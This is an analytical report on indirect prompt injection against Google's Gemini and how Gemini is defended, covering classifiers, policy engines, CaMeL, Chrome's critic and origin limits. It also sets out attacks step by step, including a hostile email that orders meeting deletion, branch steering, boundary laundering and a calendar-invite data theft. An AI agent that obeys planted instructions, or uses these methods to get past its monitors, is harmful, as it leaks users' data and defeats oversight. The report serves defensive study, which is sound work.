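The email first has to get past Gmail's ordinary filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This is the only success rate Google gives in its account of the five layers, and it doesn't measure how many injections are blocked. An email with no attachment and no dangerous link gives these filters little to detect.

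When the victim asks for the summary, content classifiers check the retrieved emails for malicious instructions. The classifiers are separate models, which Google trained partly on attacks that outside researchers had reported. Google was still rolling them out in June 2025. If all the retrieved content looks malicious, Gemini gives no answer. If only some of it does, Gemini can leave that part out and summarise the rest.

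Like any classifier, these filters can miss attacks with unfamiliar wording. False alarms can also outnumber real detections because hostile emails are rare. Suppose one email in 100,000 is hostile, and a classifier catches 95% of hostile emails but wrongly flags one harmless email in 1,000. In a million emails, it would catch nine or ten attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be genuine.

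Blocking can also help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service. Google says on its malicious content help page that if a user asks Gemini to summarize several emails and one of them is malicious, Gemini may not respond at all. That protects the user's data, but it also lets a stranger prevent the summary by sending a malicious email.

If the classifier misses the electricity email, the next layer is what Google calls security thought reinforcement, which surrounds the retrieved content with reminders to the model to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. Google's diagram also shows a reasoning step that can block a response even after the content has passed the classifier.

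Both the reminder and the reasoning step depend on a model's judgement, so a persuasive trigger could defeat them. A similar defense called Warning helped in tests by Shi and colleagues, but Google hasn't given a figure for how well the reminder works in Gemini.

The third layer checks Gemini's answer instead of the email. Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, even if the model includes them in its answer. Google says this protects Gemini from EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that used images to steal data without the user clicking anything. A fixed rule works well here because users lose little when an email summary has no outside images.

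The new rule's weakness could be its definition of "external", because Google doesn't specify whether the rule covers Google's own domains. Rehberger's 2023 attack sent data to a script on one of those domains.

Links are harder to filter because users often want them. Gemini checks web addresses using Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous sites, and replaces any it finds suspicious with the words "suspicious link removed". This should catch a known phishing page, but it could miss a site that the attacker has just set up, or a respectable site that stores whatever visitors send it. It also wouldn't remove a phone number, which was all that the false security warning in Figueroa's demonstration needed.

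The electricity email also tells Gemini to delete Friday's meetings. The fourth layer, user confirmation, can stop this attack because Gemini asks the user before running the tool. In Google's example, the user asks Gemini to delete everything on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it found before deleting them. After the smart-home study, Google said it had extended confirmations to more kinds of action, including control of devices.

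A user who asked only for a summary has good reason to be suspicious of a request to confirm deleting meetings. Confirmation requests are less useful when the attacker's action resembles something the user wanted. A later attack through Android notifications bypassed user confirmation altogether.

The fifth layer notifies the user but doesn't block anything. Google Docs, for example, shows a yellow banner with a message that Gemini has removed its response because of suspicious content, and a link to an explanation. The notice can make the user more careful with the sender's other messages. But it appears only when another layer has detected the attack, so users aren't notified of attacks that succeed.

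Google also advises users to be careful with files from unknown senders and to report malicious messages, but users can't easily report a message as malicious if its instructions are hidden in white text.

### Fixed rules and model judgements

Some of these layers apply fixed rules and others rely on a model's judgement. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains why Google uses both. The fixed part, which the paper calls a policy engine, is ordinary software outside the model that intercepts each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

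A shopping agent's policy engine, for example, could block every purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. If an injected instruction led the model to try to buy a $900 television, the engine would still block the purchase. Developers can also test such a rule and know how it will behave.

Rules are hard to write for cases that depend on context, though. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wants or may be theft. The tool calls can look the same in both cases, so a rule about that sequence would either block useful work or let the theft through.

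A policy engine can base decisions on earlier actions, such as whether the agent recently processed untrusted data. The length of time that counts as recent matters, because Rehberger's delayed attack was timed to act after Google's restriction lapsed.

Models can judge context better than fixed rules can, and Google uses smaller guard models to look for signs of attack. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can fool these models and that the models provide no absolute guarantees. They consider neither rules nor models sufficient alone.

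The combined safeguards protect more if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three when their failures are independent, but one in ten does when the same fluent wording fools them all. A classifier, a reminder and an AI judge may well share such a weakness, while a rule against loading images fails for other reasons.

### How Google updates the defenses

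Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google responds to new attacks. He writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that a company solves before moving on. If a researcher found that the electricity email still worked, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher reports the attack to Google's bug bounty program. Google also finds attacks through its own human testers, automated attack software and public disclosures.
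2. Google's security staff reproduce the attack, check whether they already know about it, classify its technique and impact, and assign it to a team.
3. Google generates variants of the attack.
4. Engineers use these to update the affected defenses.
5. Google simulates attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the updated defense.

The fixed rules are the fastest defense to update. A central Policy Engine controls which tools Gemini may call, which tools it may use in sequence, and how it handles web addresses. Engineers can change its configuration without retraining a model. In urgent cases, they can add a regular expression, a pattern that matches particular text. If the electricity email used a distinctive web address, a regular expression could block that address.

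The attacker may need only a new address to get around such a fix, much as Carta and Gardner got past Bard's apparent text filter. Regular expressions can still stop exact copies while Google works on a broader defense.

For the broader defense, Google uses a system called Simula to expand one attack into many. According to *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin et al., 2026), a model first identifies the ways examples can differ and expands each into a tree of categories. For injections, one tree might cover where the trigger is hidden, another the attacker's goal, and a third the excuse used in the trigger.

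Simula then picks a combination, such as a calendar title, stolen contacts and a fake legal notice, and writes a prompt asking a model for an example that fits. It makes some of these prompts more complex. Another model call checks each example against the requirements, and Simula rejects or revises those that fail.

Five hiding places, six goals and eight excuses would give 240 combinations. If Google generated 120 examples, each for a different combination, it would cover half of them. Generating more examples would cover the rest, but not a category missing from the trees. If the trees had no branch for phone notifications, for example, Simula could generate thousands of emails and calendar titles but no notification attacks. Davidson and colleagues warn that each expansion can miss a branch, and they use repeated proposals and a critic to reduce the risk.

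Engineers retrain the classifiers on some of the generated attacks and keep others back for validation, which shows whether a classifier has merely memorised its training data. But if both groups came from the same trees, both lack any attacks those trees omit, so a high validation score doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a new kind of attack. Engineers also use the generated attacks to revise the instructions for defenses based on large language models and to train Gemini itself.

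The final test compares Gemini with and without the changed defense. This is a good design because it can isolate the effect of one change, which Google's published comparison of Gemini 2.0 with 2.5 could not. But as Gavish describes it, the test uses attacks that Google generated beforehand, so it is closer to a static test than an adaptive one. Google's automated attack software keeps revising its triggers, but Gavish doesn't say whether it does so against each updated defense.

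The only figure Gavish gives is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how much test and training material Google can produce, not how many attacks it stops. He says training made attacks succeed less often without harming Gemini's routine work, but he gives no rate for either. Google evidently measures effectiveness internally, so it could publish at least some of the results.

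### Safeguards for tasks with many steps

By November 2026, Google had described a larger set of safeguards for Gemini tasks that involve browsing, running code and working with files, separate from its design for Chrome. Google's example is a user who asks why last month's electric bill was $389. Gemini searches their email for old bills, visits the electricity company's website and writes code to compare the figures. The hostile electricity email is now among the messages that Gemini has to read.

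| Safeguard | What it checks or controls | How it decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | Where code and the browser run | Fixed boundary | Contain them in an isolated machine |
| Pre-planner classifiers | Emails, files, web pages and tool outputs | Model judgement | Detect a trigger before the planner reads it |
| Model-level checks | Content the planner is reading | Model judgement | Help the planner ignore planted instructions |
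| Outbound link rules | Web addresses and other destinations | Fixed rules, with Safe Browsing | Restrict where Gemini goes or sends data |
| Policy Guardian | Commands, scripts, file edits and outbound requests | Fixed rules, then a model for harder cases | Allow, block, suggest a safer way or ask the user |
| Action Safety Agent | The request, earlier steps and proposed action | Apparently model judgement | Stop abusive tasks or ask the user |
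| User takeover | Sign-in and sign-up pages | The user acts | Keep the login step out of Gemini's hands |

Agent Compute Engine runs the task in a microVM, a small virtual computer that the hardware isolates from others. Each microVM has its own copy of the operating system's core. Google announced the engine as a cloud service on October 22, 2026, and was already using it for Gemini, according to IT之家's *谷歌推出 ACE 服务*. ServerNews' *Google Cloud представила Agent Compute Engine* adds that the service keeps login credentials outside the microVM, so an attacker who takes control of one can't simply copy the user's passwords from it.

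That would contain a malicious program, but the electricity email relies on Gemini misusing access the user has already given it. menow.fr's *Google explique comment il donne un ordinateur isolé à chaque agent IA* similarly notes that isolating an agent's files doesn't determine which websites the agent may contact. The isolation itself could also fail, but a more ordinary failure would be a harmful action through a permitted tool.

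Limiting the agent's permissions would help more with this email. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes a business product in which users set up automated tasks called flows. Google gives each flow only the permissions its task requires, so a hijacked flow with access to Gmail alone can't open Drive. This is easier than limiting Gemini because the owner of a flow chooses its task in advance, while a Gemini user may ask for almost anything.

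Even the Gmail flow meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, so administrators can require the owner's approval before a flow sends anything outside the organisation.

### Before and after the planner reads the email

In the electric bill task, classifiers scan the email before it reaches the planner. They also scan search results and web pages, not only the emails and files that Google emphasised in 2025.

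If a trigger gets past them, model-level checks are supposed to help the planner treat the email as information to read. These checks are the only part of the 2026 safeguards for which Google has given something close to a success rate. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* presented Google's approach to the safety of its newest model. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that this model followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in testing.

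The 0.7% is far below the published rates for Gemini 2.5, but the numbers aren't comparable unless the attacks were similar, and Punto Informatico doesn't say what attacks Google used or whether they were adaptive. The figure also measures the model's behavior, not how well the classifiers and other safeguards around it work. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model's resistance to prompt injection "world class", but complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant.

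If the trigger works anyway and the planner tries to open a web address containing the victim's email subjects, the outbound link rules apply. They restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Because the rules are fixed and sit outside the model, the attacker's instructions can't create an exception.

The rules may still permit a site that accepts data from the public, as Bard's list of trusted sites did. Gemini has to visit many unfamiliar sites to be useful as a browser, so a very short list of permitted sites isn't practical. Google hasn't published the rules in enough detail to show how it handles this.

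### Checking commands and actions

The Policy Guardian checks code and file operations. When Gemini writes a script to compare the victim's bills with peak electricity prices, the Policy Guardian inspects the script before it runs. Fixed rules quickly allow routine operations. A language model judges the ambiguous or riskier ones based on the user's original request and the session history. The Policy Guardian also blocks destructive commands and access to sensitive parts of the system.

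Google designed the Policy Guardian partly for mistakes that involve no attacker. An agent whose first attempt fails may try an unsafe shortcut, such as a command that changes files outside its task folder. The Policy Guardian can suggest a safer approach, so one bad command doesn't have to end the task.

The fixed rules could treat a harmful command as routine, or block an unusual command that the task needs. If the session history contains the electricity email, the model that judges the command also reads the attacker's text, which could include a justification for the command. A hijacked planner could also use the feedback to keep trying commands until one is allowed.

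Google uses the Action Safety Agent for actions on websites and in connected apps. It first checks the overall task for abuse such as spam or bulk purchasing, mostly to guard against misuse by the user. Then, just before an action that would change something, it compares the exact details of the action with the user's original request and the steps so far.

This comparison should help with the electricity email. The user asked Gemini to explain a bill, and Gemini has read some messages and visited the company's website. Deleting Friday's meetings doesn't fit that request, so the Action Safety Agent can pause the task and ask the user, even if they have set the tool to "Always allow".

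An attack that changes one detail of a legitimate action would be harder to catch. If the user asks Gemini to email a complaint to the electricity company, a hostile email could supply the attacker's address as the company's new contact. Gemini would still be sending the complaint the user requested, and the user may see nothing wrong with the address when asked to confirm. The system would have to establish that the address belongs to the company, which it can't do just by comparing the action with the request.

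A related Google business product also uses this kind of check. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes a language model that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and the company's rules. In Google's example, hidden text in a planning document tells an agent to delete drafts. The check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it and no company policy allows it.

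Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that the model's verdicts "may vary" and recommends that companies review them in a trial mode before letting the system block anything. The system also doesn't evaluate responses that the agent's model streams (sends piece by piece as it writes them). Google hasn't said whether the Action Safety Agent has the same gap, but a judge of this kind can fail either by deciding wrongly or because the action never reaches it.

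### When the user takes over

When Gemini reaches the electricity company's sign-in page, it hands control of the browser to the user and continues once the user hands it back. On some devices in the US, Google Password Manager can fill in a saved login on a site the user approves, without showing the password to the model.

The electricity email therefore can't easily get Gemini to reveal the password. But after the user signs in, a hijacked Gemini could still act within the account. A planted link could also lead Gemini to a false sign-in page, where a user who takes over and types the password would give it to the attacker unless they noticed the wrong web address. User takeover protects the login step, but the link rules and the Action Safety Agent have to deal with what happens before and after it.

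Before launch, Google's testers planted injections in emails, documents and web pages and tried to make the whole system fail. They looked for ways to leak data through the browser, bypass confirmation, expose Gemini's standing instructions and misuse the microVM. Google says the tests exposed gaps and that it now runs automated versions of them continuously. It hasn't reported how many attacks succeeded, how many harmless tasks the safeguards blocked, or how often Gemini asks users for confirmation.

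## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do: CaMeL and Chrome

Most of Gemini's safeguards are meant either to stop a trigger from hijacking a model or to detect, with a second model, when that has happened. Another approach is to limit what a hijacked model can do, on the assumption that some triggers will succeed. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper in which 11 researchers from organizations including Google, Microsoft, IBM and ETH Zurich argue for this approach. They recommend building agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks, and accept that such agents will be less useful.

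The case for security by design is that adaptive attacks often get past classifiers and trained models. An agent that cannot delete files while summarising an email will not delete them, however the email is worded.

### Two models and an interpreter

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model can call tools but never reads outside text such as emails and files, which go to a quarantined model that can't call tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a placeholder such as "$email-summary-1" and can tell the software to display the summary in its place.

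Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper. In their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), the privileged model writes its plan as a program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model reads this request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this one with invented function names:

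```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added two instructions to the notes, one to delete the user's files and one to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

The deletion fails because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no step that deletes anything. The false address is more dangerous because, if the quarantined model returns it, the last line of the program will send the document to the attacker. That line was part of the original plan, so separating the two models doesn't prevent the theft. Willison writes that he hadn't known about this flaw in his design until he read the CaMeL paper.

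CaMeL deals with it by attaching capabilities to every value. These are tags that record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and its tags and then allows or denies it. A policy for sending a document *d* to an address *a* could be:

```
allow send(a, d)  if  a ∈ readers(d)
otherwise ask the user
```

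If only the user and Bob have access to the document, the assistant can send it to Bob's real address without asking for approval. The attacker's address isn't among the permitted readers, so even though the trigger has fooled the quarantined model, the interpreter won't send the document there unless the user approves.

This policy wouldn't catch every change to the notes. The attacker could replace the document's name with the name of another file Bob is allowed to read, and the assistant would send him the wrong file. A stricter policy could require approval whenever the notes have influenced a call, but it would also interrupt the request when nobody has tampered with the notes.

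### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's strongest guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that the agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. An email may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. The guarantee holds even if the attacker controls everything the quarantined model writes.

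CaMeL also restricts where data can go, but this protection is only as good as its policies, which somebody has to write for each tool and keep up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that any design requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

Neither protection ensures that the assistant's answers are true. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model reads the email and the program displays what the model wrote. Injected text in the email can add a false warning about a stolen password, as in the attacks on Gmail summaries, without making an extra tool call or sending data anywhere. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise CaMeL for leaving the final output unchecked and propose scanning it for suspicious instructions. That scan would rely on a model's judgement,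 which CaMeL was meant to avoid. Adversarial training could complement CaMeL by making the quarantined model less likely to write the false warning.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem when the request is to follow a file's instructions. If a user says "pay the bill as the file instructs", whoever wrote the file chooses the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. One was a payment of this kind, which the CaMeL paper places outside its threat model. The other was barely an attack, because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the scoring software found the attacker's text in the quotation.

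Garby and colleagues also found leaks in how CaMeL tracks data. For example, a program might mark a customer as rich, remove the mark if their balance is low, and email someone if the mark is still there. When the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL doesn't connect the mark with the balance. It allows the email, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. An attacker can't write this program and would need a user whose request led the privileged model to write something like it.

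Data can also leak through the loop that reruns failed programs, because CaMeL doesn't track that loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about private data, and repeated attempts could reveal the rest. Tallam and Miller describe a similar problem with loops inside a program. If the program requests a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests.

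These leaks matter most for the claim that CaMeL is secure by design. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and its designers called formal verification a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and in both failures the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. Better tracking can't prevent such failures, because the agent did what the user asked.

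### How CaMeL did on AgentDojo

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four sets of applications. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same set.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
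| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair, the user might want a bill paid while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. Ordinary code scores both goals by comparing the simulated accounts and inboxes before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a trigger that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

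The results below include CaMeL's published figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues report in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) but couldn't fully reproduce. The results without a defense come from their own runs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's released software with adaptations.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
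|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defense | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL, published | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* rerun | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |

CaMeL's added security would leave users with many unfinished tasks when there is no attack. The published completion rate without an attack has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but even the top of that range is well below 83%. Under attack, however, GPT-4o completed slightly more tasks with CaMeL than without it. Attacks hardly affected CaMeL's completion rate, presumably because a trigger can't change a plan the privileged model has already written.

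Tallam and Miller quote a 67% completion rate from an early version of the CaMeL paper. Rates vary so much partly because CaMeL depends on how well the underlying model writes programs. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7, whose programs usually retrieved the right information but stopped before finishing the task. Stopping early also makes the security result look better, since an agent that never reaches the payment step can't pay the attacker.

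Policy checks cause much of the remaining drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three times each and found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved its completion rate, to 18 out of 48. Some tasks require the kind of data flow that a policy should forbid, such as paying money into an account whose number came from a file. A real product could ask the user to approve the payment instead of giving up. This would turn some of the AgentDojo failures into confirmation requests, which are better for the user but still interrupt them.

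The same study tested CaMeL with and without its policies. In 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attacker needs a tool call that the user's task would never include, so writing the plan in advance normally stops the attack. In the other 47, the plan already contains a step the attacker could use. On these pairs, 3 of 141 attacks succeeded against CaMeL with one model when the policies were off, but CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on.

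In one surprising case, planning in advance did not protect the agent. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. The attacker could then choose the tool calls, and only the policy checks would have stopped those calls.

CaMeL also takes more computation to run. Tallam and Miller estimate that splitting the work between two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defenses that only filter text or change the prompt.

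Bhagwatkar and colleagues question whether such elaborate defenses are necessary. They had a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. With GPT-4o, this simple filter also reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks when there was no attack. But they also argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. A better-worded attack might still get past the filter. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so its 0% is more likely to hold up against new attacks of the same kind.

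### Assistants made of several agents

Gemini's orchestrator delegates work to specialised agents, and CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether a system is still safe if every agent in it runs CaMeL separately. A user asked their orchestrator to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The attack then went like this:

1. A database agent retrieved the applicants' records, one of which contained a trigger.
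2. The orchestrator had its quarantined model summarise the records, without its privileged model seeing them.
3. The orchestrator put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent.
4. The notification agent's privileged model read those instructions as a trusted request from its user. It wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The hostile text became trusted by moving from one agent to the next, even though no agent broke its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the data.

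On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering therefore seems rare in ordinary tests, though an attacker who knows about it could try to cause it deliberately. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. If that pattern continues, this kind of defense will reduce task completion less as models improve. Without such a defense, a more capable model can be easier to attack.

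Another extension checks the program before it runs. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a policy may block the last step after an hour of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks that none breaks a rule. The rules can cover the order of events, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the check finds a forbidden path, the privileged model can use that path to repair the plan. This avoids wasted work, but the check can't use facts that are available only when the program runs, such as the actual address in the meeting notes.

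### Why a browser is harder

CaMeL's policies work best when a tool call has a clear meaning. For example, software can check the recipient of an email. But a click at a certain point on the screen might log the user in, delete a file or open a hostile website, depending on what is there.

The privileged model also can't see the screen, so it has to plan for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had it write plans with a branch for each situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

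An attacker could still exploit the plan's branches, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already had a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attack requires no new step in the plan, and a policy on clicks can't easily distinguish a real notice from a fake one.

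### How Chrome limits its agent

Gemini in Chrome can browse websites and take actions on them for the user. Google's design lets the planner read web pages, which makes the agent more flexible than CaMeL but leaves the planner open to injection. The design also limits what a hijacked planner can do (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Before the agent acts, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic compares the planner's proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives information about the action but none of the unfiltered web content. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner tries to send a message, the critic should veto the action. It then gives the planner feedback to help it try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. The Action Safety Agent makes a similar comparison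 for other Gemini tasks.

The critic doesn't see web pages, so it is harder to fool than a judge that reads the same hostile text as the planner. But the planner proposes the action, and a hijacked planner might describe it misleadingly. Parker claims only that a page can't poison the critic "directly". Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the critic is also a model making a judgement. It has less context than the planner, and may not be able to tell that a reasonable-looking click is on the wrong button.

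Chrome's other main limit concerns origins. An origin is roughly one website, and browsers have long stopped code on one origin from reading data on another. An agent that works across websites could undo this protection by carrying data between them. Google's design therefore keeps two lists for each session:

- **Read-only origins** are sites whose content Gemini may read.
- **Read-writable origins** are sites where it may also click and type.

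If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable. The agent could copy the ingredient list to the supermarket's site but couldn't open the user's bank site. Chrome also hides from the model any embedded content from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement. To add an origin, the planner needs approval from a gating function that doesn't read web content.

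A fixed rule also lets the model write only web addresses that are already known and public. This should block the trick that worked on Bard, because an address with someone's private text added to the end is unlikely to be known already.

The first version of the system tracked only the read-writable list. Parker says Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them. The full design therefore describes Google's plans in December 2025 better than it describes what Chrome enforced at the time.

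Even the full design does little against hostile text on a site where the agent is supposed to act. If a user asks the agent to answer their email on Gmail's website, the attacker's message and the "Send" button are on the same origin, so origin limits can't separate them. The defense then depends on the critic, the user, and a classifier that scans each page for injections.

### Usefulness, approval and deployment

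| | CaMeL | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Can outside text change the plan? | It can select a branch but can't add one | Yes, because the planner reads pages |
| What limits the damage? | Data tags and policies | The critic, origin limits and confirmations |
| Evidence on usefulness | Large losses on AgentDojo | No published completion rate |
| Evidence on security | 0% attack success in the AgentDojo runs above | No published attack success rate |
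| Status | Research software | Part of a Google product |

Chrome's design almost certainly interferes less with ordinary tasks than CaMeL's, since the agent can read a page and change its plan. Google hasn't published figures showing how much this flexibility reduces security. It has at least some of the numbers, since Parker writes that engineers judge each change by the success rate of automated attacks on Chrome.

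Both designs sometimes ask for the user's approval. CaMeL can decide whether to ask based on where data came from, so it might ask before sending a document to an unfamiliar address taken from the meeting notes, but send the same document to a known colleague without asking. Chrome decides mainly based on the type of action. It requires confirmation before visiting certain banking or medical sites and before signing in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Users will therefore see some of Chrome's requests even when nothing is wrong, though the critic can reject a bad action without involving them.

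The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people who see too many approval requests may start approving everything. Well-chosen policies could reduce the number of requests, but the AgentDojo results suggest that strict policies would interrupt many legitimate tasks. Chrome's requests are easier to understand, because most people can more easily judge whether they meant to buy something than whether an address came from a trustworthy source.

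CaMeL has influenced at least one Google product. Parker says the critic's architecture was "inspired partially by" CaMeL and Willison's two-model design. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) repeated the connection to CaMeL when describing Chrome's auto browse feature. Neither account mentions CaMeL's interpreter, its data tags or a plan written before the agent reads anything. As described, the critic shares only CaMeL's idea of keeping one trusted model away from hostile text. Google's descriptions of Chrome don't establish whether CaMeL runs in any other product.

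## Later thefts of calendar and company data, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the security companies Tenable, Noma Security and Miggo Security published new ways to extract private data from Google's AI products. All three sell security products, so they benefit when such flaws sound alarming. Miggo's *Don’t Accept This Invite! How We Weaponized Google Calendar to Break Gemini* (2026) advertises a webinar on how its attack turned Gemini into "a silent corporate spy", with gifts for attendees. TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution* notes Noma's claim that its platform can "secure and govern your AI and Agents". The flaws were still real, and Google acted on each one.

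### A calendar event as the way out

Miggo's attack, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on January 19, starts with an invitation, like the smart-home attacks. The trigger is in the event's description. The Hacker News, quoting Miggo's report, describes steps that amount to this:

1. The attacker invites the victim to an event whose description contains instructions in ordinary language.
2. The victim asks Gemini a routine question, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.
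3. Gemini reads the calendar to find the answer and takes in the attacker's description.
4. Gemini follows the instructions. It summarises the victim's meetings for a particular day, creates a new event and writes the summary into that event's description.
5. Gemini gives the victim a harmless answer, for example that the time is free.
6. The attacker opens the new event and reads the summary.

The last step works only if the attacker can see the new event, which Miggo says was possible "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Many companies let employees see the details of each other's events, so a colleague could read the new event. A colleague could already read the victim's ordinary meetings, but not those marked as private. Gemini would have copied the private ones into an event without that protection, which may be what Miggo means by getting around Calendar's privacy controls.

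TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* gives a different account, in which Gemini also adds the attacker to the new event. That would let a complete stranger carry out the attack under most settings. The Miggo passages that both outlets quote don't mention this step, so it is safer to assume that the attack depended on how the victim's company shared its calendars.

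In earlier thefts, the data had to reach a server outside Google, which Google's rules on images and links are meant to prevent. Those rules did not apply to Miggo's attack because Gemini never opened an outside address. The data stayed inside Google Calendar, which then showed it to someone who should not have seen it.

Google can't simply remove the feature that made this possible, because people want an assistant that creates events and fills in their descriptions. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News about a different product, said that any field, log or file a model can write to may become a way to get data out.

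Google had reason to expect this route, because Shi and colleagues had used it in their calendar tests. Those tests left out the safeguards around the model, but Miggo's attack got past them too.

One reason may be that Miggo's attack needed only the Calendar agent. It apparently worked as soon as the user asked about their schedule, whereas the smart-home attackers had to delay their trigger because they needed a second agent.

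Google's confirmation requests for actions such as deleting an event didn't help either, since Miggo reports that Gemini created its event without any action by the user. Deleting a meeting can do more damage to a calendar than adding one, so stricter checks on deletion make sense for protecting the calendar itself, but they make less sense for keeping its contents private, because a new event can expose private information to anyone who can read it.

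Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Google used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, and that it missed this one because the instructions looked innocuous. Users ask for both summaries of a day's meetings and new calendar events, and the two actions amount to theft only when they are combined and somebody else can read the result.

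Mint's *Researchers find Google Gemini can be used to steal your private data* says that Google's security team confirmed the finding and mitigated the vulnerability. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) says that Google added new protections, but doesn't describe them. A fixed rule would block this route without having to recognise the trigger. Under that rule, every event Gemini creates would be private and have no guests unless the user asks otherwise.

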